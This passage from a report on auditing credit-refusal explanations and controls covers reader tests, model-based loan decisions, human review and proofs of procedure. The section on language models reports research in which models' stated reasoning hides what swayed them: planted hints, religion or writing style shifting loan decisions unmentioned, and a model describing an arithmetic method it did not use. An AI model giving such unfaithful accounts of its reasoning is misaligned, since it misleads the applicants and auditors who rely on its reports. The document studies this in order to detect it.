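Other studies find clearer benefits from some formats. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), 236 people estimated house prices with the help of an AI system. One group received no explanation, and the others received importance scores, a single counterfactual, or a counterfactual with ranges. Only the group with ranges estimated prices significantly better than the group with no explanation. The group with ranges also relied on the AI more, which was sensible because the AI was usually more accurate than the participants. But none of the explanations made people significantly better at predicting the AI's estimates.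 "€640 or less" is a range of this kind, although a house-price task is only indirect evidence about refusal letters.

Explaining a decision in prose may also help. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Martens and colleagues in which a language model turned SHAP results into short stories. General users found the stories more convincing than the raw results in 93% of cases, and their understanding of the model, when tested, tended to improve greatly. However, raw SHAP output is a weak baseline because few people can read it without training.

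An explanation can convince readers without being useful to them. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) cites research in which users rated explanations with no real content as satisfying as ones they could act on, and other research in which explanations led people to accept more incorrect AI recommendations. A lender that measures satisfaction might therefore rate its stock phrase as highly as its most useful letter.

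However, people do not accept everything they read. In a claim-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants reported using an AI system's explanations in 55.5% of cases when the system was right and 48.1% when it was wrong. Some noticed mistakes because the explanation did not fit the evidence. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 participants made significantly fairer parole decisions when they saw a visual explanation of the AI's bias, but their tendency to defer to the AI did not fall significantly.

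In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require under the GDPR, most of the experts did not find the sample credit explanations helpful for understanding a bank's decision or suitable for assessing whether it was lawful. If an applicant cannot use such an explanation to contest a decision, the problem may be the explanation rather than how carefully the applicant read it.

### A reader test for auditors

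These results suggest that an auditor should judge a letter's clarity by how well readers do tasks with it, and ignore how clear they say it is. She should first confirm that the letter is true, because people can understand a false letter. She could then recruit 100 adults who have never worked for a lender and give each of them four tasks to do with the letter in front of them.

| Purpose | Task | Correct answer (constructed case, fourth letter) |
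|---|---|---|
| Understand | Pick the facts that lowered the score from a list of six | Income, debt payments and missed payment, but not age, postcode or savings |
| Contest | Compare the letter with the applicant's papers and report any error that affected the result | For half the readers, a loan statement shows €640 instead of €720; for the rest, everything matches |
| Get a review | Say whom to contact and what that person can do | The review team, where a new officer can change the decision |
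| Change | Say which would have been enough alone: debt payments of €700, debt payments of €630, or no missed payment | Only debt payments of €630 |

In the second task, half the papers contain no error, so a reader who challenges everything will be right only half the time, as will one who accepts everything. In the last task, someone who guesses yes or no for each of the three options has a one in eight chance of getting them all right.

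A reasonable pass mark is 87 correct answers out of 100 on *each* task. It is based on a judgement that at least 80% of all likely readers should succeed, since below that level more than one refused applicant in five would misread something important. The mark has to be higher than 80 because a sample can score above the true rate by chance. If the true rate were exactly 80%, a sample of 100 would produce 87 or more correct answers less than 5% of the time.

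The mark also has to be achievable. In Belton and colleagues' experiment, at least 92% of every group challenged the refusal that was based on wrong data. If 92% of likely readers can do a task, a sample of 100 will reach the mark about 97% of the time. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reports 87.5% correct judgements in a pre-test, so the mark is demanding but realistic. A lender with more vulnerable customers, or one whose decisions could lead to people losing their homes, should start from a higher minimum than 80%.

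The auditor should not average the results across tasks. If 98, 97 and 96 readers passed three of them but only 60 found the error in the papers, the average would be nearly 88, even though the letter would fail the people who most need to contest a decision.

The auditor needs to test separately whether readers can question the lender's rule. Even the best group in the FCA experiment noticed a missing factor only 51% of the time, so almost any letter would fall short of an 87% pass mark. Instead, she could give readers a case in which the lender ignored large savings, and check whether they notice the omission more often with the new letter than with the old one or a plain list of data. She would need nearly 400 readers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points.

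Paid volunteers are probably more practised with forms than many applicants, and they are not dealing with a recent loan refusal. The auditor should therefore include people who read with difficulty or in a second language, and report their results separately. If the lender changes the template or the scoring table, it should repeat the test, since a new joint deduction or a reworded threshold could confuse readers who understood the old letter.

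## When the decision comes from a language model or an agent

The lender in the constructed case could write its fourth letter because its table has only three inputs and always gives the same score for the same inputs. A large language model generates text in response to any text it receives, and its answer to the same text can vary. A lender could give it an applicant's payslip, credit report and covering letter, along with the lending policy, and ask it to approve or refuse the application. An agent is a system in which a language model also chooses its own steps and uses tools, for example to request a credit report.

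Methods such as SHAP need a list of inputs, which a covering letter doesn't have. An analyst could treat every word as an input, but deleting "not" from "I have not missed a payment" reverses the sentence's meaning instead of removing a fact. A counterfactual search, which looks for the smallest change that leads to approval, might find a politer closing line. That would correctly describe how the model behaves but wouldn't help the applicant.

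Language models also usually choose each word partly at random, so the same file can lead to a refusal in one run and an approval in the next. The lender rarely built the model itself. It typically starts from a foundation model, a general-purpose model that a provider trained on data the lender never sees, and the lender may not learn when the provider changes that model. Researchers have this problem too. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested DeepSeek-R1 through an online service and could not rule out that the model had been updated since an earlier study.

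In a system of agents, one model may collect the documents, a second may assess them and a third may write the letter. An accurate explanation of the last step may not reveal a mistake in the first.

### What a model's stated reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This gives the lender what looks like the explanation an applicant needs, at almost no cost, but the text may not accurately reflect how the model reached its decision. Researchers on language models call this kind of fidelity "faithfulness".

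Researchers usually test whether a model's reasoning discloses what influenced its answer by adding a hint to a question. Young gave 12 models with publicly available weights 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint was a Stanford professor's supposed opinion, and another was the model's own supposed answer in an earlier conversation. If a model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted the hint as an influence and checked whether the reasoning acknowledged it. In 41,832 runs, models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, not counting a hint that only reordered the options.

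Young assessed the reasoning in two ways. In the first, another language model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, a keyword search counted any mention of the hint as an acknowledgement, and a panel of three models judged the remaining cases.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to the single judge | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
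| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the grading system expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| **All five** | **69.7%** | **82.6%** |

The professor's row has the widest gap. The reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but in almost half the cases the judge did not find that it relied on him. A loan decision could raise the same problem if the reasoning mentioned an applicant's postcode in passing and then gave her debts as the reason for refusal. Auditors have to decide beforehand whether a mention alone is enough.

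The acknowledgement rate also varied widely between models, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale by the single judge's count, and model size predicted it poorly. Chen and colleagues (2025), whose earlier experiment Young used as a template, found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, perhaps because the hints were more explicit and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. A lender therefore can't apply a published test's rate to its own system, also because multiple-choice questions with one planted hint are very different from a loan file.

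In a rougher keyword count, Young found mentions of the hints in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. This result matters more for letters because the text an applicant receives would normally be based on the answer. The letter could therefore omit an influence that is plainly visible in the lender's own files.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models from 2025 on loan, hiring and university admissions decisions. The loan test used 2,500 synthetic applications. Software listed facts that might sway a model, wrote two versions of each application that differed in one such fact, and compared the decisions. It reported a fact if changing it shifted decisions significantly and the model cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

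Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants. Only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped cited religion. In one pair with identical debt-to-income ratios, the ratio was described as an insurmountable concern in the refusal and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval. Either explanation would look reasonable to someone who had not seen the other.

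At that rate, if religion had tipped 50 refusals out of 1,000, an auditor who read all 1,000 explanations would find it cited in about six. The researchers use "bias" to mean any systematic shift, fair or unfair. The software also sometimes wrote descriptions of unlikely applicants. A lender would still want to know about such a shift in either direction.

#### Using the reasoning as partial evidence

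There is still a decent case for keeping and reading the reasoning. Young cites work by Baker and colleagues arguing that a chain of thought can be informative even if it doesn't perfectly match the model's computation. Arcuschin and colleagues cite an argument that on sufficiently complex tasks, a model needs the written steps to reach its answer. An auditor can also check those steps. If the reasoning for the constructed applicant puts her debt payments at 54% of her income, the auditor can recalculate the figure and find that it is 45%.

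Most usefully, the auditor can test a reason that appears in the text. If the reasoning cites the applicant's age, the auditor can change the age and run the file again.

A factor's absence from a model's written reasoning is much weaker evidence than its presence. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that even when a model needs its written reasoning, that text may not contain everything the model used. If a thousand explanations never mentioned religion, that would not show that religion played no part. Reading the reasoning is therefore close to asking a credit officer why he refused someone. It counts only as inquiry, so an auditor also needs other evidence. The lender should store the text, but label it as model output and keep it separate from the record of tested reasons.

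### Tracing the computation inside the model

Researchers can also look inside the model using an attribution graph, which shows how internal features influenced one another and the output for one prompt. A feature is a pattern of activity that researchers can match to a recognisable concept, such as "Texas". To draw the graph, they build a more readable stand-in for parts of the model and trace the connections in it. They then test the graph by suppressing or swapping features in the original model to see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

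*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) presents such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. Asked how it had got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The graph showed that this description was false, which nobody could have learned from the description alone.

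The method is far from ready to explain a refusal to a loan applicant. The graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A prompt of a few dozen words could take hours to analyse, and a loan file may run to thousands. The lender would also need access to the model's internals, which providers of closed models do not normally give. Even a complete graph might show only that features for debt and lateness pushed towards refusal, but the applicant needs to know whether the lender had the right figures for her debts and whether paying €80 less a month would have been enough.

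Probes require less computation. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect one thing from a model's internal activity. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which probes predicted whether a model would use a planted hint. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes did as well as a language model that read all of it, and they did better after the model had written it. This suggests that much of the decision can be settled before the explanation begins. But a probe detects only what researchers trained it to detect. An auditor might use one to choose files for closer testing, but it would not directly help the applicant.

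### Records and repeated runs

An auditor can ask for better evidence than the model's own explanation. She should start with the full input, because a language model's decision can depend on anything in it.

| What the lender stores | What an auditor can find out |
|---|---|
| The full prompt, with the version of the lender's instructions | What the lender asked the model to do |
| The applicant's documents, as the model received them | Whether a page was missing or belonged to someone else |
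| Passages the system retrieved, with their dates | Whether the model worked from the current lending policy |
| Every tool call and its reply | What the credit agency returned that day |
| The model's exact version and settings | Whether anyone can run the same model again |
| The reasoning, the answer and each handoff between models | Where a fact changed on its way to the decision |

The tool replies need storing because a new request to the credit agency would return today's data. The handoffs matter most for agents. Suppose that in the constructed case the applicant's credit report shows one missed payment, but the agent that reads it passes on a summary describing "several missed payments". The deciding model receives the summary but not the report, so its reasoning would cite several missed payments, and a log of that step alone would make the refusal look well founded.

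In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) propose a record they call decision–action lineage. It covers each step from the source data through retrieval, inference, recommendation and decision to the action and its effects, with one entry for each handoff between agents. They also distinguish between a model's output, an agent's decision and an agent's action. If a lender logged only the action, it could not tell whether the model recommended refusing the loan, or recommended requesting more documents and another component changed that to a refusal.

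Complete records let an auditor recalculate the 510 from the scoring table, but with a language model they only let her recreate the input, and the output may differ the next time. She therefore needs to run the stored file many times and report how often the result is the same. The lender could adopt this control objective: "Before a refusal goes out, at least 19 of 20 runs on the stored file also give a refusal; otherwise an officer decides the case." This filter is fairly loose, because a file that the model would approve 15% of the time would still have about an 18% chance of meeting the 19-run threshold and being refused without an officer's decision.

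Random variation also complicates tests for hidden influences, since a decision may flip when nothing relevant has changed. Arcuschin and colleagues deal with this by comparing flips in each direction. If b applications change from refusal to approval when the tester adds a fact, and c change the other way, the statistic is:

(b − c)² / (b + c)

Suppose an auditor adds a sentence to 1,000 stored applications and 100 decisions flip. Chance alone would produce a statistic above 3.84 less than 5% of the time. If 52 decisions flip towards approval and 48 towards refusal, the statistic is 0.16, which is well within the range expected by chance. If the split is 70 to 30, the statistic is 16, so the sentence almost certainly matters. An auditor who tests many facts needs a stricter cut-off, because some will exceed 3.84 by chance.

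### The refused loan, with the model deciding

In this version of the constructed case, the lender replaces its table with a language model, which it gives the applicant's file and an instruction to follow the lender's policy on loans. The model rejects her application, citing her debts and the missed payment. An auditor then runs the stored file through the model 100 times and does the same with four altered versions.

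| File (constructed case) | Refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| As the lender stored it | 85 |
| Same documents in a different order | 80 |
| Debt payments of €640 instead of €720 | 52 |
| No missed payment | 31 |
| No covering letter | 64 |

The lender ran the file once, so on these figures she had roughly a 15% chance of getting the loan with the same papers. With 100 runs, the true refusal rate could plausibly be from about 77% to 91%. The drop from 85 to 80 refusals when the documents are in a different order may therefore be chance, but the drop from 85 to 64 when the covering letter is missing is almost certainly a real effect.

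Something in her letter counted against her, and the model's reasoning did not mention it. It could be her phrasing, since writing formality was among the unstated influences that Arcuschin and colleagues found. The auditor could test this by rewriting the letter in several styles while keeping the facts the same.

The two reasons the model gave seem to have mattered, so a letter citing them would be partly true. But the lender has no threshold to disclose and can't promise the applicant that any particular change would be enough. With debt payments of €640, her chance of approval would be close to even. The lender could honestly tell her only that lower debts would have made approval more likely.

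The lender could run each file 11 times and take the majority result. For her original file, that would cut the chance of approval from 15% to about 0.3%, so two applicants with identical papers would nearly always get the same answer. A majority vote would not help much in the €640 case or remove the effect of the covering letter, and the model's criterion would still be unknown.

### The refused loan, with the model only reading

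Alternatively, the model can extract facts from documents and a written rule can make the decision. Young describes a related approach by Lyu and colleagues, in which a model translates a question into code and the code produces the answer. The code is therefore a faithful account of how the answer was produced, though the translation can still be wrong. Young notes that the method does not extend to open-ended reasoning that can't be translated into symbols.

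In the constructed case, the model would fill in three fields:

| Field (constructed case) | Value | Where the model found it |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €1,600 | August payslip, "net pay" line |
| Monthly debt payments | €720 | Credit report, list of open loans |
| Missed payments | One, March 2026 | Credit report, payment history |

Version 4.2 of the table then gives 510, and the lender can send the fourth letter unchanged. The covering letter cannot affect the score, because the table has no entry for it. Anyone can calculate what would have been enough, and only the reading remains uncertain.

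Reading errors can still decide a case. If the €720 included a loan the applicant had already repaid, and her real payments were €640, she should have scored 570 and got the loan. The letter gives the figure and its source, so she has a fair chance of noticing. Errors in her favour are harder to catch because nobody would complain about them. If the model took her gross pay of, say, €1,950 as her income, neither the income mark nor the debt mark would apply, and she would score 600.

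An auditor should therefore compare extracted fields with the original documents for approvals as well as refusals, and report results by field and document type, since a model that reads printed payslips well may do badly on photographs or documents in another language. Even a low error rate per field can leave many files with a mistake. If a model gets each field right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, all three fields will be right in 97% of files, but with forty fields only 67% of files would be fully correct. Where the model cannot find a value or two runs disagree, the file should go to a person. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the IAIS gives insurers similar advice for AI systems that encounter unexpected conditions.

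The design can also fail without anyone noticing if some fields call for judgement. "Monthly income" is a factual field, but a lender that adds "Is this applicant's income stable?" has given part of the decision back to the model. To test a field, the lender can ask whether a clerk who has never seen the lending rules could check it against a line in a document. The lender could write this into a control objective: "Every field that the model fills in is linked to the words or figures it came from, and a second reader who sees only that passage records the same value."

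One drawback is that the table, unlike a language model, cannot take into account a covering letter, which might explain that the applicant missed the March payment because she was in hospital. The lender could have the model flag such explanations and send them to an officer, who would decide and give his own reasons. The drawback seems small for loans compared with the benefit of giving applicants reasons they can check, because a lender can write down most of what it cares about. It would be larger for decisions that depend mainly on open-ended text, such as choosing between grant proposals.

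### What supervisors have said

In 2025, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues named large language models among the systems that are often difficult to explain. They also cited a warning from FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, that people cannot critically assess AI results they can't understand, explain or reproduce. A lender may be unable to reproduce a language model's result even when it has kept every record.

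In April, US agencies left generative and agentic AI out of SR 26-2 and promised a request for information, which the OCC said would come "in the near future". There was still no sign of it by early December. In November, the agencies extended the comment period on proposed guidance about third-party risk, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026). That separate proposal may matter to lenders who buy their models.

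*Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, accepts that the old framework did not fit language models but says removing it without a replacement is risky. It predicts that examiners will still ask banks how they test and challenge these models. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reports that examiners had begun asking about AI during routine examinations by June.

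The closest replacement is the OCC's "Super Intelligence" framework for examiners, issued on 4 November. The OCC considers it more applicable to generative and agentic systems than to other models, which stay under the April guidance. A lender that separates extraction from decision could therefore have its document reader covered by the framework and its scoring table by the April guidance.

The OCC suggests that controls could grow stricter as the potential consequences of failure increase, however sophisticated the system is. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. By the same logic, a model that decides on loans would need stronger controls than one that only extracts data from payslips. But if the payslip model's output leads directly to an automatic refusal, the model should not be treated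 as a drafting aid.

The OCC says little about explanation. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists explainability among the factors a bank could consider when it classifies a system's risk. The OCC acknowledges that complexity and opacity can make an outcome harder to explain but do not change a bank's legal duties. It treats prompts, outputs and logs as data that a bank may need to govern, and suggests adapting validation to systems whose outputs vary. All of this is optional, so an auditor can use the framework only as she would use SR 26-2, to question a bank's own policy.

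Better Markets, a group that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, criticised the framework for not addressing the risk that AI rejects creditworthy applicants without a clear reason. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that the group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. Regulation B already largely meets the first demand, since it requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal however they reached it. Independent audits would address a larger gap, because an examiner who reads a plausible adverse action notice from a language model has no official test for whether the stated reasons are true.

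The umbrella group for state authorities has separately published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, so many lenders may face those questions first. State attorneys general want Congress to reverse the federal agencies' approach of leaving agentic AI out of their guidance (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

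## Proving that the controls work

An explanation describes how a lender reached a decision. Evidence of control shows that the lender designed its checks well, that staff carried them out, and that errors stayed within set limits. Lenders sometimes offer an explanation when an auditor asks for evidence of control, but a lender can have either one without the other.

Suppose a lender uses a scoring table and sends letters that state every deduction correctly. Its policy also requires an annual check of each deduction against borrowers' repayments, but nobody has done one for three years. An analyst then runs the check and finds that borrowers with a missed payment on file default about as often as similar borrowers without one. The lender has been refusing people for a poor reason, even though its letters stated that reason accurately.

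The second lender uses a neural network that nobody can interpret. Each quarter, independent validators compare its predictions with actual repayments, and the lender's policy allows a gap of at most one percentage point in any score band. Last year they ran all four checks, found one gap of 1.4 points, and had the model corrected within two weeks. The controls over this model work, but if an applicant asks why she was refused, the lender can offer only a post hoc explanation that may be wrong.

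### Can proof of procedure replace explanation?

Some people would be content with the second lender. If a firm tests its results, monitors its model and can prove that it followed its stated procedure, they see little need for anyone to understand the model. Benchmarking against other models, which SR 26-2 accepts as a way to assess conceptual soundness, fits this view.

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016), in *Accountable Algorithms*, make the best-known case for proof of procedure. They argue that publishing a rule does not prove that anyone used it. A refused applicant who reads the rule can still suspect that an official made an exception of her. They want organisations to prove "procedural regularity", which means that:

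- the same rule produced every decision;
- the organisation fixed the rule before it knew whom it would be judging;
- the rule and the inputs are enough to reproduce each decision;
- nobody with an interest in the result controls any random choices.

Two cryptographic tools make this possible without publishing the rule. With a commitment, the organisation computes a short code from a file and publishes the code, which reveals nothing about the file but prevents the organisation from substituting a different file later. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data.

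In the constructed case, the lender would:

1. publish a commitment to version 4.2 of its scoring table before using it;
2. commit to the applicant's data and her result when it scores her;
3. publish a proof that this table, applied to these data, gives this result.

An expert acting for the applicant could check the proof without seeing the table. If the applicant went to court, a judge could order the lender to reveal what it committed to. A published commitment is better evidence than a file fingerprint in the lender's own log, because a dishonest lender could replace both the file and the log entry.

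The argument works best for lotteries. Kroll and colleagues redesign the American diversity visa lottery, which awards up to 50,000 visas a year. Chance decides who wins, so explaining why a particular entrant lost would be pointless. But the loser can reasonably ask for proof that nobody rigged the draw, and the cryptography can supply it.

Proponents can also point out that statistics on thousands of decisions can show whether a lender refuses women more often than similar men, while a single letter cannot. Kroll and colleagues add that a system that relies on people to audit the decisions made about them will miss departures from the rule that favour those people.

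The opposing view is that evidence about a whole system cannot show one person whether her case was decided correctly. Suppose again that the hypothetical applicant's debt figure includes a loan she has already repaid, and that she should have been approved. The lender commits to the wrong figure, the proof correctly confirms that version 4.2 gives 510, and one wrong refusal barely changes the statistics. Only the applicant has the loan statement that would expose the mistake, and she will not know to produce it unless the lender tells her which figure it used.

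Random checks are unlikely to reach a candidate harmed by bias. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) compared ways of choosing which hiring decisions to review. Checking 5% of decisions at random found 6% of the candidates whom bias had harmed. When software first ranked the decisions by their estimated bias, checking the same number found 55%. The other 45% would still need another way to have their cases examined.

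People seem to want a way to challenge AI decisions. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) had respondents choose between hypothetical hiring processes. Adding a human decision-maker made them about 27 percentage points more likely to choose a process. A right of appeal and a right to opt out of AI each mattered more to respondents than a bias audit of the whole system. These results suggest that an audit certificate would not satisfy most applicants, though they do not prove that appeals find mistakes.

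Neither a proof of procedure nor a letter to the applicant is enough evidence on its own. The proof matters to the applicant because it can show that the lender applied its usual rule to her, which a letter cannot show. But it does not show whether her data were correct or the rule was sensible. Kroll and colleagues accept that an organisation can consistently apply a bad policy, and they say that making a rule transparent does not replace individual review of particular decisions.

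The type of decision should determine how much of an explanation a proof can replace. For a lottery, a proof can replace reasons completely. A loan depends on facts about the applicant, and she is often the best person to check them, so the lender has to disclose at least those facts and how they affected the result. A proof could still reduce how much of the rule the lender has to reveal, which would help a lender with a real trade secret.

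*Whither Algorithmic Accountability*, a paper from the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, divides cases differently. It describes explanations as valuable for important decisions made by simple algorithms. For important decisions made by complex algorithms, it discusses measures such as proof of procedural regularity and error analysis. This division is practical, but it could leave people without an explanation when they are least able to work out the reasons themselves.

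The computation required is another limit. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can be inefficient for some applications. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a system that produced zero-knowledge proofs about how a model was trained. It worked for logistic regression, but its developers still had to reduce the computation it needed and extend it to more complex models. Such proofs would be much easier for a lender that uses a scoring table than for one that uses a large neural network.

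### Exceptions for models that are hard to explain

In 2025, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues proposed a compromise in which bank supervisors would let firms use some complex models that fall short of the normal explainability standard. Such a model would have to perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones, and its explainability gap would have to be limited. Supervisors would also consider how risky its use was.

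The firm would then add compensating controls, which are safeguards that make up for a requirement it cannot meet. A lender with a neural network might use these:

| Safeguard | How the constructed lender might apply it | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability tests | Rescore 200 stored applications every month, and have an outside firm repeat the test | A mistake that the model makes every time |
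| Output monitoring | Investigate if the weekly refusal rate changes by more than 5 points | Errors present since the model's first day |
| Human oversight | Have an officer review every refusal within 20 points of the threshold | Errors in lower scores, or ones the officer accepts |
| Automatic halt, or "circuit breaker" | Stop automated refusals if the model rejects 80% of a day's applicants | A small but steady number of wrong refusals |

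Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also suggest better data governance. They say a firm using a model that could seriously affect consumers or the firm's soundness should be ready to stop using it as soon as someone finds a relevant flaw. They are more cautious about models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold. Supervisors might allow complex models only for certain exposures, or set a stricter minimum for the resulting capital figure.

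The proposal is reasonable in principle, but it does not quantify a "limited" gap or "significantly better". A lender could set its own conditions, such as requiring the network to classify at least 200 more loans in every 10,000 correctly than the best readable model, and requiring the stated reasons to pass fidelity tests for applicants near the threshold. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest comparing models on substantially different inputs, which would make it harder for a lender to pick one flattering dataset.

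More seriously, most of these safeguards protect the lender better than the applicant. They may stop a faulty model from approving too many bad loans, but none produces reasons for a refusal. Even if a supervisor waived a model risk standard, Regulation B or the GDPR would still apply, so the lender would still need a separate control over its refusal letters.

Auditors also have to test compensating controls. A circuit breaker may never have tripped because the lender has had no emergencies or because it has been disconnected. The auditor can submit a batch of invented applications that should trip the breaker in a test copy of the system, then record whether the refusals stop and how long that takes.

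### Does human review work?

Human oversight is probably the most popular safeguard, but the evidence that it works is mixed. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for either a job or a loan. Some had no AI help, while others saw grades from either a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" system that favoured men and Germans.

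The screen clearly showed how each characteristic affected the grade, for example with plus signs beside "male" and minus signs beside "female". The researchers also warned users of the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but these users followed its recommendations as readily as others followed those of the fair system. Participants without AI tended to favour women. Those using the fair system showed no such preference, and those using the generic system discriminated against women.

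Participants did not follow either system blindly. Even when one applicant's grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They had only a few euros at stake, so real loan officers might take more care. But in later interviews, Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals tended to put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

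Overrides can make decisions worse. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who decided on bail with the help of an algorithm. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. They were more likely than the rest to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to striking events.

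Loan officers can also improve lending decisions. In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu describes a field experiment in which some officers could see the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation. These officers did not disagree with the algorithm much more often than the others, but their overrides were better. Most of the improvement came from a few cases in which the algorithm's stated factors seemed to contradict one another. The officers refused fewer qualified borrowers without approving significantly more who later defaulted. Lu also found that too much disagreement with the algorithm made decisions worse.

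Lu's officers could check the contradictions they saw against the case in front of them, whereas the professionals in the European experiment saw a preference for men and had no instructions for dealing with it. This may explain why reasons helped in the first study and did little in the second, although the tasks differed in many other ways.

Reviewers also need information that the model does not have. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a company that lends to small businesses. Its officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they gathered "soft" information, which is hard to quantify, and less when their own interests conflicted with the company's.

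But a review that helps the lender may cost the borrower money. *Second Opinions* studied the online lender LendingClub, which randomly selected some borrowers for human verification. The reviewers' adjustments predicted defaults that the AI had missed. Because of those adjustments, reviewed borrowers also paid significantly higher interest rates than unreviewed borrowers with identical profiles.

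Lenders often have people review only the cases where the model is uncertain. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that this can leave members of protected groups worse off than the model alone would, for instance if a loan officer turns an uncertain approval into a refusal. Some reviewers do better than the model, but nobody can reliably identify them in advance.

Which cases are reviewed matters as much as the reviewer's skill. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a small study of AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. In the constructed case, the applicant scored 55 points below the threshold. An officer who reviews only refusals within 20 points of the threshold would never see her file, however good he was at finding mistakes.

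Regulators have also become more sceptical. According to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board consider human checks on individual outputs an inadequate way to manage generative AI. They want firms to make someone responsible for the whole process. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard bad recommendations, even after several rounds and with an explanation of the algorithm.

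An auditor should test whether a review team corrects mistakes, rather than accept the team's existence as evidence that it does. She could add 40 invented files to the team's queue. Twenty would contain an error that changed the result, such as a repaid loan listed as unpaid, and the other 20 would be correct. A reasonable standard might be that reviewers find at least 17 of the errors and overturn no more than three of the correct decisions. She should report both figures, because a reviewer who overturned every decision would find all the errors.

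If the team does badly, better tools may help. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested software that helps people check documents in debt cases and cites its sources. Users' accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and they spent over 25% less time on each requirement. The hypothetical lender could also link every figure on its score sheet to the page it came from.

### Auditing 60 refusal letters

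Suppose the hypothetical lender has a control that reads "every refusal carries the true main reasons". An auditor first has to decide what "true" and "main reasons" mean. She takes "true" to mean that the reasons match the deductions the scoring software logged. This follows Regulation B, which requires reasons to describe the "factors actually considered or scored". The lender's policy defines the main reasons as all the deductions, so she does not have to decide which mattered most.

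She then tests the design by reading the procedure and following one refusal from the application to the letter. The scoring software logs the deductions, a template at each branch turns them into sentences, and an officer compares the letter with the score sheet line by line before initialling it. The procedure has no step for updating the templates when the scoring table changes, which she notes as a weakness. She still concludes that the design can meet its objective, because the officer's comparison would catch an outdated template.

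She tests how the control operated in October and November 2026. Every branch had moved from version 4.1 of the table to version 4.2 by then, so she is testing one control throughout. The lender refused 2,000 people in those two months. She draws 60 of them at random from the scoring log rather than the folder of sent letters, because the folder would omit anyone who was never sent one. Before opening any files, she decides that a missing letter, a missing deduction or a wrong amount will each count as an error.

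A sample of 60 cannot prove that all 2,000 letters are correct. If a proportion p of the letters are wrong, the chance of drawing n correct ones is roughly (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the one-sided 95% upper limit for a sample with no errors:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a sample of 60 letters contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 4.9%. If 4.9% of the lender's letters were wrong, a sample of 60 would still contain no errors about one time in 20. The limit rises quickly if the sample contains errors.

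| Errors in 60 letters | Error rate in the sample | 95% upper limit | Wrong letters among 2,000, at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.9% | About 97 |
| 1 | 1.7% | 7.7% | About 153 |
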